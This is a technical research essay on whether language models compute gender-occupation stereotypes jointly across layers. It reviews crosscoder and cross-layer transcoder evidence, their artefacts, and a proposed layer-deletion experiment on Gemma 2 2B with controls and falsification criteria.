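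$$c^{\text{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}, \qquad S_\ell = \text{average of } \left|\frac{f_i - f_i^{(\text{no } \ell)}}{f_i}\right|$$

A latent that covers four layers might have decoder norms of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Its norm coherence is then 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. If hiding the first layer lowers the latent's activation by 80%, hiding the second by 10%, and hiding each of the other two by 5%, the effects add up to 1.0 and the largest is 0.8, so the functional coherence is only 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The latent helps to reconstruct all four layers but gets most of its information from the first.

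That pattern was typical in Pythia-410M, where norm coherence averaged more than 7 out of 8 and functional coherence averaged about 2. In plots of decoder norms alone, nearly every latent would appear to span the middle of the network.

Demou and colleagues hide layers from the crosscoder while the language model runs unchanged, so their results don't show that the model's features span only two layers. If the residual stream contains identical copies of a gender feature after layers 2, 3 and 4, the crosscoder can read the feature from layer 2 alone or read a third of it from each layer. The activation is the same in both cases, but the functional coherence is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Functional coherence therefore depends on which copies the crosscoder uses and doesn't show which layers wrote the feature.

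Demou and colleagues interpret the low value as a failure of crosscoders to learn features that span layers, and they propose two changes. Their fmxcoder builds the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared components, so training at one layer also affects the others. During training, it also hides each layer from the encoder with probability $p$, usually 5%, but must still reconstruct every layer. With eight layers and $p = 0.05$, at least one layer is hidden for about 34% of tokens. A latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours latents that read several.

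The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence. Latents with high coherence tended to respond to concepts, such as US states and cities (6.9) or verbs of advocacy (7.1), while those with low coherence tended to respond to surface patterns, such as digits (1.0). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the number of latents rated as having a clear meaning rose from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma 2 2B. These counts come from one training run per model, and Demou and colleagues caution that such a judge isn't always reliable.

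Even a better dictionary of this kind wouldn't show whether the model spreads a concept over layers. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily from about 2 when no layers were hidden to about 4 when each layer was hidden 10% of the time. The language model was the same throughout, so the increase came from how the dictionary was trained. Sharing components between layers made no difference unless layers were also hidden. If we trained an fmxcoder and found a gender latent with a coherence of 6, this might only mean that gender information was available at six layers, which persistence alone would make possible, and that the training rewarded reading all of it.

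Latents didn't need to be spread across layers to detect concepts well, either. One test was to classify the biographies in Bias in Bios using a single latent. In Gemma 2 2B, the best latent scored 68% with an ordinary SAE, 56% with a standard crosscoder and 82% with an fmxcoder trained without hiding any layers. Averaged over six such tests, hiding layers during training lowered the scores of all four models.

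### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder trained on the residual stream describes what has accumulated there. To find out which layers contribute to a feature, we need a dictionary that describes what each layer writes. A *transcoder* does this for one MLP by reading the MLP's input and predicting its output from a few latents. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) lets each latent write to later MLP outputs as well. With $f^s$ for the latents that read at layer $s$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

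$$\hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{s \le \ell} W^{s \to \ell} f^s$$

where $W^{s \to \ell}$ contains the directions in which those latents write at layer $\ell$. Kaneko and colleagues give this form, leaving out the constant terms. A latent reads at one layer only but can write in a different direction at each layer from there on.

The table shows what ideal dictionaries would learn about the gender feature in the four-layer toy model, assuming that the MLPs write it. The numbers are decoder norms at layers 1 to 4.

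| What the model does | Crosscoder on the residual stream | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 writes the feature and it persists | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Four layers each write a quarter | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 at each layer |
| Layer 1 writes a quarter and the others amplify it | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 at each layer |
| Layer 2 writes the feature and layer 3 is a dormant backup | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

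The CLT separates persistence from joint computation much more clearly than the crosscoder does. But it can't distinguish joint computation from amplification, because the layers write the same amounts in both cases. It also misses the dormant backup, because layer 3 writes nothing in the CLT's training runs.

Researchers use transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how latents affect one another on a particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for a model with one transcoder per layer. Transcoders replace the MLPs, and the attention patterns and scaling factors stay fixed at their values for that prompt. With the set of active latents fixed too, everything left is linear, so the effect of one node on another is a simple product:

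$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths from it to the target. If the "female name" latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to the "nurse" latent, it adds 0.6 to the input of "nurse". The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the possible next words. Researchers drop the weakest connections.

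Even a small prompt can involve many latents, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges those with the same role into "supernodes", typically 30 to 50 per graph. It also uses a helpful control for interventions, comparing the chosen latents with an equal number of random latents at each layer. The choice of layers alone therefore can't explain a difference in their effects.

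An attribution graph for "Julia works at the hospital as a" could in principle show whether "female name" leads to "nurse" through an intermediate step. But the graph describes the transcoders that replaced the model's MLPs, and these can make the same predictions as the model using different computations.

### How a CLT can skip a step

A small network with hand-set weights shows how this can happen. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and has to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". XOR is true if its two inputs differ, so the answer is true if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

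$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer has one neuron, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which outputs 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. All nine values occupy separate directions in the residual stream, so this is a multi-step circuit by construction. If we erase the first layer's output before the second layer reads it, the second layer always outputs 0.

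A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructs both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it uses only eight latents, all at the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activate when one of the pairs is equal. The CLT has replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained on the same network, do use latents at the second layer that read the intermediate values.

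This error is especially serious for our purposes because it produces a latent that reads at one layer and writes at two, which is what we would also expect from joint computation. A CLT could merge "female name" and "nurse" in the same way, into one latent that activates on women's names near the word "hospital" and writes the gender at an early layer and the occupation at a later one. The attribution graph would then omit the intermediate step, and the stereotype would appear to come directly from the words in the prompt.

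The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends on the length of a latent's output vectors for all layers joined end to end, so one latent with four vectors of length 1 counts as $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate latents, one per layer, would count as 4. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a separate latent for that layer. Lindsey and colleagues train crosscoders with a penalty that adds up the lengths layer by layer, which removes this difference.

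### Do CLTs skip steps in real models?

The evidence from language models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same data with a joint loss had similar numbers of active latents across layers, so the activations don't explain the imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the most likely next word came from CLT latents at the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across layers. This comparison is less well controlled because the two sets of transcoders came from different projects.

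One case study examined the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from a common software licence and which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. Per-layer transcoders contain latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another verb in the same form. Suppressing these latents made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had no counterpart to them, and its graph suggested that the model simply looks up the memorised text.

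One objection is that the toy network has only 16 inputs, and a lookup table that works there may need far too many latents in a language model. Another is that the shortcut may not matter if it always gives the right answer. A good test would be to give the toy network and its CLT inputs other than 1 and −1 and see whether their outputs diverge. If they do, the CLT would mislead us about how the network behaves in new situations. If they agree, we could trust the CLT's predictions more, but we still wouldn't know that it uses the same procedure as the network, because different procedures can give identical answers everywhere, as different ways of multiplying two numbers do.

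The licence example may show only that this CLT missed one feature. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer transcoders could equally have introduced a step that the model doesn't take. The penalty explanation is also uncertain, because an informal attempt to train CLTs for Qwen 3 with the lengths added up layer by layer barely changed how many latents were active at each layer.

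The toy network shows that a CLT can turn a two-step circuit into a single latent that writes at several layers. Finding such a latent for a stereotype therefore doesn't establish that those layers compute it jointly. This error would also tend to make stereotypes look more jointly computed than they are, because the CLT's shortcut removes intermediate steps.

### No direct evidence on stereotypes yet

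No one seems to have published a crosscoder or CLT study of demographic attributes or stereotype associations. Demou and colleagues used biographies from bias research, but only as a general classification test.

Of the topics on which researchers have tried a cross-layer dictionary, toxic language is the closest to social bias. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a higher layer's activations from a lower layer's, representing each token with one of a limited set of concept vectors. They removed the most important concept from each text's representation and measured how much worse a probe became at recognising toxicity. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy fell by 5.9%, compared with 9.6% for a version of the method trained on one layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell by 30.1% and 28.8% respectively. Using two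 layers therefore gave no clear advantage in these larger models, though it did in BERT and RoBERTa. A text can be toxic without expressing a stereotype, and a drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the concept affects what the model writes.

The closest evidence on gender comes from circuits of ordinary model components. *GKnow* (2026) compares the circuits that a Llama model uses for factual gender, such as when a pronoun indicates it, and for stereotypical gender, such as when the only cue is an occupation. It measures how fully a circuit found for one task recovers the model's performance on another. Circuits for factual gender recovered most of the performance on stereotypical tasks, and vice versa. A circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes fully recovered performance on predicting it from pronouns.

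This seems to conflict with Shan and Mueller's finding that recognising a group and stereotyping an occupation depend partly on different latents. Both could be true, because one attention head or MLP can carry many latents. The circuits may also overlap because the tasks require similar answers. In *GKnow*, circuits for predicting a gender recovered 77.2% of performance on average when applied to other gender predictions, but 72.9% on pronoun predictions. Some of the shared components may therefore only help to produce the answer. We can't tell from either result whether the layers in such a circuit each supply part of one gender feature or pass different features from one to the next.

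## What experiment would test the claim, and what results would count against it?

Most published results on stereotypes fit joint computation, a multi-step circuit and redundancy about equally well. To find out which is right, we have to delete what each layer adds to the residual stream, first alone and then together with other layers, and compare the losses. Nobody seems to have done this for a stereotype. A small team could do it with one graphics card, an open model and pretrained dictionaries.

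### Choosing a model and its dictionaries

Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with 26 layers, is a reasonable place to start. Shan and Mueller found that its instruction-tuned version identified the gender of 80.8% of names correctly but did much worse on race, so gender is the safer choice. The attribute is the gender of a name, and the association is the link between occupations and genders that makes "she" more likely after "The nurse said that".

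*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free library for drawing attribution graphs, supports two CLTs and a transcoder for each layer of this model. According to its documentation, the model can run on free cloud GPUs with 15 GB of memory. The CLTs are for the base model, so the team should first check that the base model recognises gender too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open licences for the other transcoders it uses but says it used these CLTs with their author's permission, so anyone who wants to publish modified copies should ask the author.

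The best second model is Gemma 3 1B. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, but they provide extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity.

| Model | Public dictionaries | Use in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
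| Gemma 2 2B | SAEs and transcoders; CLTs with 426,000 and 2.5 million latents | Main test |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAEs and transcoders; CLTs with 256,000 and 512,000 latents | Second model, comparison of seeds |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoders; a CLT with 524,000 latents | Check on another model family |
| GPT-OSS 20B | A CLT | Later check on a larger model |

Some design choices in Gemma Scope 2 could distort a count of layers. Its crosscoders cover four layers, but each latent reads from only one of them. Hiding the other layers can't change the latent's activation, so its functional coherence is always 1. The CLTs come with or without a skip connection, which predicts part of each MLP's output directly from its input. This connection can pass on a rotated copy of a gender feature without activating any latent. The version without it is therefore safer for counting layers, although McDougall and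 colleagues found that skip connections improve reconstruction.

McDougall and colleagues also start their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer SAEs. They go through the layers from first to last, and whenever they choose a latent, they rule out the most similar latents in later layers. If layers 5 and 12 both have a gender latent, the dictionary may start with only the one from layer 5. In the crosscoder they tracked, the latents stayed fairly close to their starting values during training. Results from two training runs with different seeds could therefore agree just because both runs started from the same SAEs. A team could instead train its own CLTs from random starting values, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists an EleutherAI library for doing this on modest hardware.

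### Writing the prompts

Each prompt has a partner that differs from it in one token, such as "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that". The outcome is the gap

$$G = \big[\text{logit(she)} - \text{logit(he)}\big]_{\text{nurse}} - \big[\text{logit(she)} - \text{logit(he)}\big]_{\text{engineer}}$$

If the model gives "he" a higher probability after every occupation, that difference cancels out. Pairs such as "Julia said that" and "Ben said that" measure the attribute in the same way.

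We would take names and occupations from Shan and Mueller's lists. We would use half of the names, occupations and sentence templates to find the gender directions and choose latents, and keep the other half for the test. Before deleting anything from the model, we would drop the names whose gender it gets wrong. In Shan and Mueller's experiments, these were mostly names with an ambiguous or less common gender marker, such as Jiao and Chiharu, which the model often labelled female.

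Suppose the test half contains ten occupations that the model links with women and ten that it links with men. With five new templates, this gives 500 prompt pairs. But the pairs share only 20 occupations, so we should estimate the uncertainty by resampling occupations. Treating the pairs as 500 independent observations would make the results look far more precise than they are.

A second test set, such as Winogender, should require a different kind of answer from the first. We would make all our choices using the first set and measure the effect on the second, as Tumurchuluun and colleagues did when they selected latents using MBBQ and tested the effect of removing them on SHADES.

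### Finding the gender directions and latents

At each layer, we compute the difference between the average activations for women's and men's names, and the same difference for the two groups of occupations. These two directions span what we can call the gender plane. We train probes on names and test them on occupations to see whether the directions have anything in common, and use a transfer matrix to measure how much each direction stays the same between layers.

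The dictionaries provide a second description of the same features. We look for CLT latents that are active on the intact prompts, respond differently to the two prompts in a pair, and change the gap when we switch them off. A latent must meet all three conditions. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether small open models choose a rhyme word before they write the line, as Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin selected CLT latents by the words they promote, and in all seven experiments these latents were inactive at the position where steering worked best. The steering therefore showed what the latents could make the model do, but the model may normally choose words another way. If we selected gender latents the same way, we would find ones that promote "she" and could miss ones that recognise women's names.

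We also check each CLT latent that seems to write at several layers against the original model. For example, if a latent writes at layers 5, 9 and 12, we delete the corresponding part of layer 5's output in the original model and see whether layers 9 and 12 still write their parts. If they stop, the later layers depend on layer 5, and the CLT has combined a chain of steps into one latent.

Measuring functional coherence requires an ordinary crosscoder, whose latents read from several layers. This step takes the most compute, and the team could leave it until the end. Demou and colleagues trained their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B on 500 million tokens, using the open library SAELens. Because the training method strongly affects functional coherence scores, a gender latent's score is meaningful only relative to those of other latents in the same crosscoder.

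### Deleting what each layer adds

Let $w_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$'s attention block and MLP add to the residual stream at one position. We run both prompts side by side and replace

$$w_\ell^{\text{nurse}} \;\to\; w_\ell^{\text{nurse}} - \tfrac{1}{2} P_\ell \left( w_\ell^{\text{nurse}} - w_\ell^{\text{engineer}} \right)$$

with the opposite change in the engineer run. $P_\ell$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the gender plane. If layer 8 adds 0.9 along a gender direction after "nurse" and 0.1 after "engineer", it now adds 0.5 in both runs. The edit leaves the rest of its output as it was, and later layers respond to the change as they normally would. The effect of the deletion is the part of the gap that disappears:

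$$E_\ell = G - G_{\text{without } \ell}$$

We should delete at the occupation and at the last word in separate runs, because copying a feature can look like a separate computing step. Suppose layer 4 writes "probably a woman" at "nurse", and an attention head in layer 10 copies it to the last word, "that". Deleting what either layer writes removes the whole effect, as it would in a multi-step circuit, even though layer 10 has computed nothing new. The runs at the occupation show which layers built the feature there. We count the embedding as layer 0 because it may contribute too.

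We then repeat the deletions with the whole difference between the two runs instead of only the part in the gender plane. This also removes differences unrelated to gender, such as the topic of medicine, but it doesn't depend on having found the right directions. The two prompts have identical vectors at "that" before layer 1. Deleting every layer's whole difference there therefore always brings the gap to zero, so this version is informative only for smaller sets of layers.

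At the occupation word, Gemma 2 2B has 27 possible contributors, which form 351 pairs. Deleting each contributor and each pair on 500 prompt pairs takes 378,000 runs, but each is only a few tokens long. We then delete larger and larger sets of layers, because testing only pairs would miss a feature that any one of three layers can supply.

### Two indices

We need one number for how many layers are involved and another for how they combine. The two indices below are proposals that nobody has validated for this purpose.

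The *effective number of layers* is

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_\ell E_\ell\right)^2}{\sum_\ell E_\ell^2}$$

where both sums leave out negative effects. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament. It gives 1 if one layer has all the effect and 4 if four layers have equal effects. A negative effect means that deleting the layer widened the gap, so that layer is a counterweight, and we report it separately.

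The *interaction* of a set of layers $S$ is the effect of deleting them together minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I(S) = E_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} E_\ell$$

It is zero if the layers add their contributions, negative if they form a chain, and positive if they can replace each other. For two layers, it corresponds to the growth score that Gong and colleagues used to find backup heads, except for the sign of the effects.

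All numbers in this table are invented. They describe a four-layer model with a gap of 2.0 logits.

| Pattern | Effects of deleting layers 1 to 4 | Sum | Joint effect | $N$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.1, 1.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Joint computation | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step circuit | 1.8, 0.1, 1.9, 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1.8 |
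| Amplification | 2.0, 1.0, 0.67, 0.5 | 4.17 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −2.2 |
| Redundancy | 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 3.4 | +1.8 |

For joint computation, $N$ is $2.0^2$ divided by $0.16 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.25$, or 3.9. Neither index is enough by itself. Amplification has a high $N$ even though the feature starts in a single layer, and only the negative interaction distinguishes amplification from joint computation.

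The effective number fails when all single effects are close to zero, as they are under redundancy. The value of 3.4 in the last row comes from differences of a few hundredths of a logit, which could be noise. If the measured effects had been 0.00, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.00, $N$ would have been 1.2.

Small single effects don't prove this failure, because if 20 layers shared the computation equally, each would also account for only 0.1 of the 2.0 logits. But those effects would add up to the joint effect, whereas the effects of redundant layers add up to almost nothing. We should report $N$ only if the sum of the single effects is at least, say, half of the joint effect. If the sum is smaller, the interaction is more useful to report.

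The interaction can also mislead, because its positive and negative parts can cancel. Suppose half of the gap comes from layers 1 and 2, either of which can supply that half alone, and the other half comes from a chain in which layer 4 depends on layer 3. The single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the joint effect is 2. This gives $N = 2$ and $I = 0$, the same as if layers 3 and 4 had computed the feature jointly. Computing the interaction for each pair distinguishes the two cases, since here it is +1 for layers 1 and 2 and −1 for layers 3 and 4.

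As with any comparison of separate and joint deletions, we should calculate both indices for each prompt pair before averaging.

### A matched concept with no social content

Even if the link between nurses and women involves six layers, that may not be unusual, because transformers may spread most concepts over about six layers. In the crosscoder of Demou and colleagues, a latent for vampires and other supernatural beings had a functional coherence of 6.7 out of 8, and one for companions, such as friends and colleagues, had 6.8. A gender latent with a similar score would be no more spread out than these two.

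The most important control is therefore to run the whole procedure on concepts without social content. Grammatical number is a good match for the gender of names. It has two values, and a noun's form usually shows which one applies, just as the name Julia indicates a gender. Number also affects a later word, since "The key on the table" takes "is" and "The keys on the table" takes "are".

Grammatical number is a poor match for the stereotype, because nothing in the form of "nurse" indicates a gender, so the model must have learned the link. The state an American city belongs to is a closer match. After "The mayor of Houston said that people in", the model should prefer "Texas" to "Florida", and if we replace Houston with Miami, it should prefer "Florida". However, Houston is always in Texas, while many nurses are men. Typical colours, such as yellow for bananas, may be closer still, because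 they are tendencies that the context need not support. In each case, we should also match the size of the gap, how common the words are and the distance between the two positions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effective number of layers is 6.2 for gender and occupations and between 5.1 and 7.0 for the other concepts. The stereotype would then be spread across several layers, but this would reflect transformers in general rather than bias. If the other concepts were between 1.5 and 3, the stereotype's wider spread would need explaining. In both cases, the 6.2 matters to someone who wants to edit the model, because editing one layer is unlikely to remove a link that six layers supply.

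One control concept would not be enough, since any two concepts probably differ a little. We would need at least 19 non-social concepts. If gender were no different from them, it would then have a 5% chance of having the highest value, which meets the usual threshold for significance. This is feasible because each added concept requires only new prompts and more runs.

### Random directions and general ability

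A deletion could change the output just because any change of that size would. To check this, we replace the gender part of each deletion with a random vector of the same length. Random vectors may be too weak a test, since they mostly point in directions the model rarely uses. A stricter test uses differences between the activations for unrelated words, scaled to the same length.

Jacopin's results show why we need this control for the pattern over layers as well as for the size of the effect. Steering the rhyme latents worked only at or next to the last token, and 25 of the 30 randomly chosen latents Jacopin steered also had their strongest effect at the last token. Without the random latents, this pattern could have been mistaken for a finding about rhymes. The rhyme latents differed from the random ones in the size of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, they raised the probability of the target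 word to 0.48, while no random latent raised the probability of its most promoted word above 0.000004. In one Qwen3 model, the difference was only fourfold, and Jacopin didn't count that case as evidence.

A late layer has a short path to the output, so any change there might affect which pronouns the model predicts. If random changes produce the same pattern across layers as deleting gender information, the pattern shows where the output is easy to change and isn't evidence of where the model computes gender.

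We also have to check that the model still works. Chandna and colleagues corrupted 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Large that they had identified as important for bias. For their two gender prompts, this reduced bias by 3% and 1%, but it also reduced performance on a test of grammatical judgement by 6% and 10%. A team should measure the model's prediction error on ordinary text after every deletion and discard any deletion that raises the error much more than the random changes do.

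If the model stops predicting "she" after "Julia said that", this shouldn't count as general damage, because the name and the occupation may activate the same gender feature.

### Results that would count against the claim

The experiment tests the claim that several layers each add part of the same feature, which links an occupation with a gender. The claim would pass if the layers' separate effects on new occupations added up to their joint effect, their contributions pointed in similar directions, and the pattern recurred on the second test set. The stronger claim that this is specific to bias would also require $N$ to be higher than for the non-social concepts.

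The clearest evidence against the claim would be a single layer that accounts for the effect. If deleting layer 9 removes 1.9 of the effect's 2.0 logits, deleting any other layer does nothing, and deleting more layers together with layer 9 adds nothing, then layer 9 alone has written the feature, even if probes can read gender at all later layers. If the other layers also have large effects and the interaction is strongly negative, the model uses a chain or amplifies the feature. That would refute joint computation, but the stereotype would still need more than one layer.

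Dictionary evidence would count against the claim if latents that look widely spread turned out to depend on one layer. For example, if a CLT latent appears to write gender at layers 5, 9 and 12, but deleting the write at layer 5 stops the other two, the layers aren't working in parallel. A crosscoder latent that covers eight layers but has a functional coherence near 1 would also count against the claim, but only if latents for other concepts in the same crosscoder score much higher. Otherwise, the crosscoder may have learned to read every concept from one layer.

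Evidence that the layers don't share a feature would also count against the claim. Probes trained at one layer would fail at the others, and the candidate latents would be active on different words. Both results are needed. Probes could fail because a layer rotated the feature without changing its meaning, and latents could be active on different words because a layer wrote the same direction in response to new words.

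Finally, the result could disappear when the wording changes. When Chandna and colleagues corrupted the top edges in GPT-2 Large, bias became 9% worse for "Afghan people are so" but fell by 71% when the prompt began with "As expected,". To check for this problem with gender, we would compare the effects of all layers between two sets of differently worded templates. If the pattern is nearly the same in both sets for grammatical number but not for gender, the finding about gender is unstable even though the method is stable.

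Repeating the experiment with new dictionary seeds or a second type of dictionary, such as per-layer transcoders, can overturn only the conclusions that depend on latents, because the deletions in the gender plane don't use a dictionary. None of these repetitions shows that another language model would learn the same arrangement, so we also have to repeat the deletions in separately trained models.

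### Results that would settle nothing

Some failures could be mistaken for evidence against the claim. In the simplest case, the model shows little or no bias on the prompts. If the logits for "she" and "he" differ by only 0.1, there is too little bias to measure how much each layer contributes. The team should set a minimum gap in advance, for example 1 logit, which multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 2.7. It should also try several kinds of prompts before giving up, because Jacopin's base models never rhymed on bare prompts but rhymed 78% of the time with suitable priming.

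A poor dictionary can hide a feature that the model uses. In Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin steered the same family of rhymes with two different CLTs. One raised the probability of the target word to 0.009 and the other only to 0.0000015, from the same starting value. Part of this difference may come from the choice of latent, since in one experiment swapping a single latent changed the increase from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Before trusting a negative result, we should check that the dictionary works on an easier case. If switching off its gender latents doesn't change the probability of "she" after "Julia said that", then finding no effect with "nurse" is uninformative.

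The feature may also be non-linear, so that no plane contains it. Deleting the gender plane would then have little effect, while deleting the layers' whole differences would have a large one. The same pattern would appear if we had chosen the wrong plane, or if the occupations differed in some other way that affects pronouns. With any of these explanations, we would need a better description of the feature before drawing a conclusion about the number of layers.

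### What if bias is not one concept?

One objection is that the question is badly posed because "bias" covers many unrelated things. The evidence for this is fairly good. Chandna and colleagues found almost no shared edges between gender and nationality, Tumurchuluun and colleagues found no latent that worked the same way for all categories, and Shan and Mueller's best rule for race backfired for education.

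Even a single stereotype may be too broad a category, because an average across occupations can hide opposite changes. When Shan and Mueller removed the latents that affected race labels for names, the labels became more even for sheriffs and engineers but more lopsided for janitors and carpenters.

The objection holds for any experiment that pools different kinds of bias. Suppose the model computes a gender stereotype in layer 4, one about nationality in layer 12 and one about age in layer 20, each with a gap of 2.0 logits. Averaged over the three stereotypes, each of these layers has an effect of 0.67 logits, and the effective number of layers is 3, even though each stereotype depends on only one layer. The pooled result is therefore not evidence that any single bias is distributed across layers.

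The objection is weaker against an experiment on one attribute and one association. Whether several layers jointly link "nurse" with "she" is a well-defined question, even if the answer is different for the link between old people and phones. But a result for one stereotype wouldn't justify generalising to the rest.

A separate experiment can then test whether stereotypes share a mechanism in the model. We delete the directions for one association and measure the gaps for all the others, including non-social ones such as matching cities to states. If there is a shared mechanism, deleting the gender directions should reduce the age gap more than it changes the city-state gap.

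Shan and Mueller's results are weak evidence of such an overlap. Removing the latents with the most influence on education labels also reduced gender bias by 9.7% and race bias by 9.4%. But all three tasks used the same list format, so the latents may have supported the format. Removing the same latents during a non-social task with that format would show whether they did.

The comparison should also include justified inferences. A model continues both "The queen said that" and "The nurse said that" with "she", but only the second continuation is a stereotype. If both continuations depend on the same layers and directions, the model may have no separate category for biased associations, and the two inferences would differ only in whether the context supports them.
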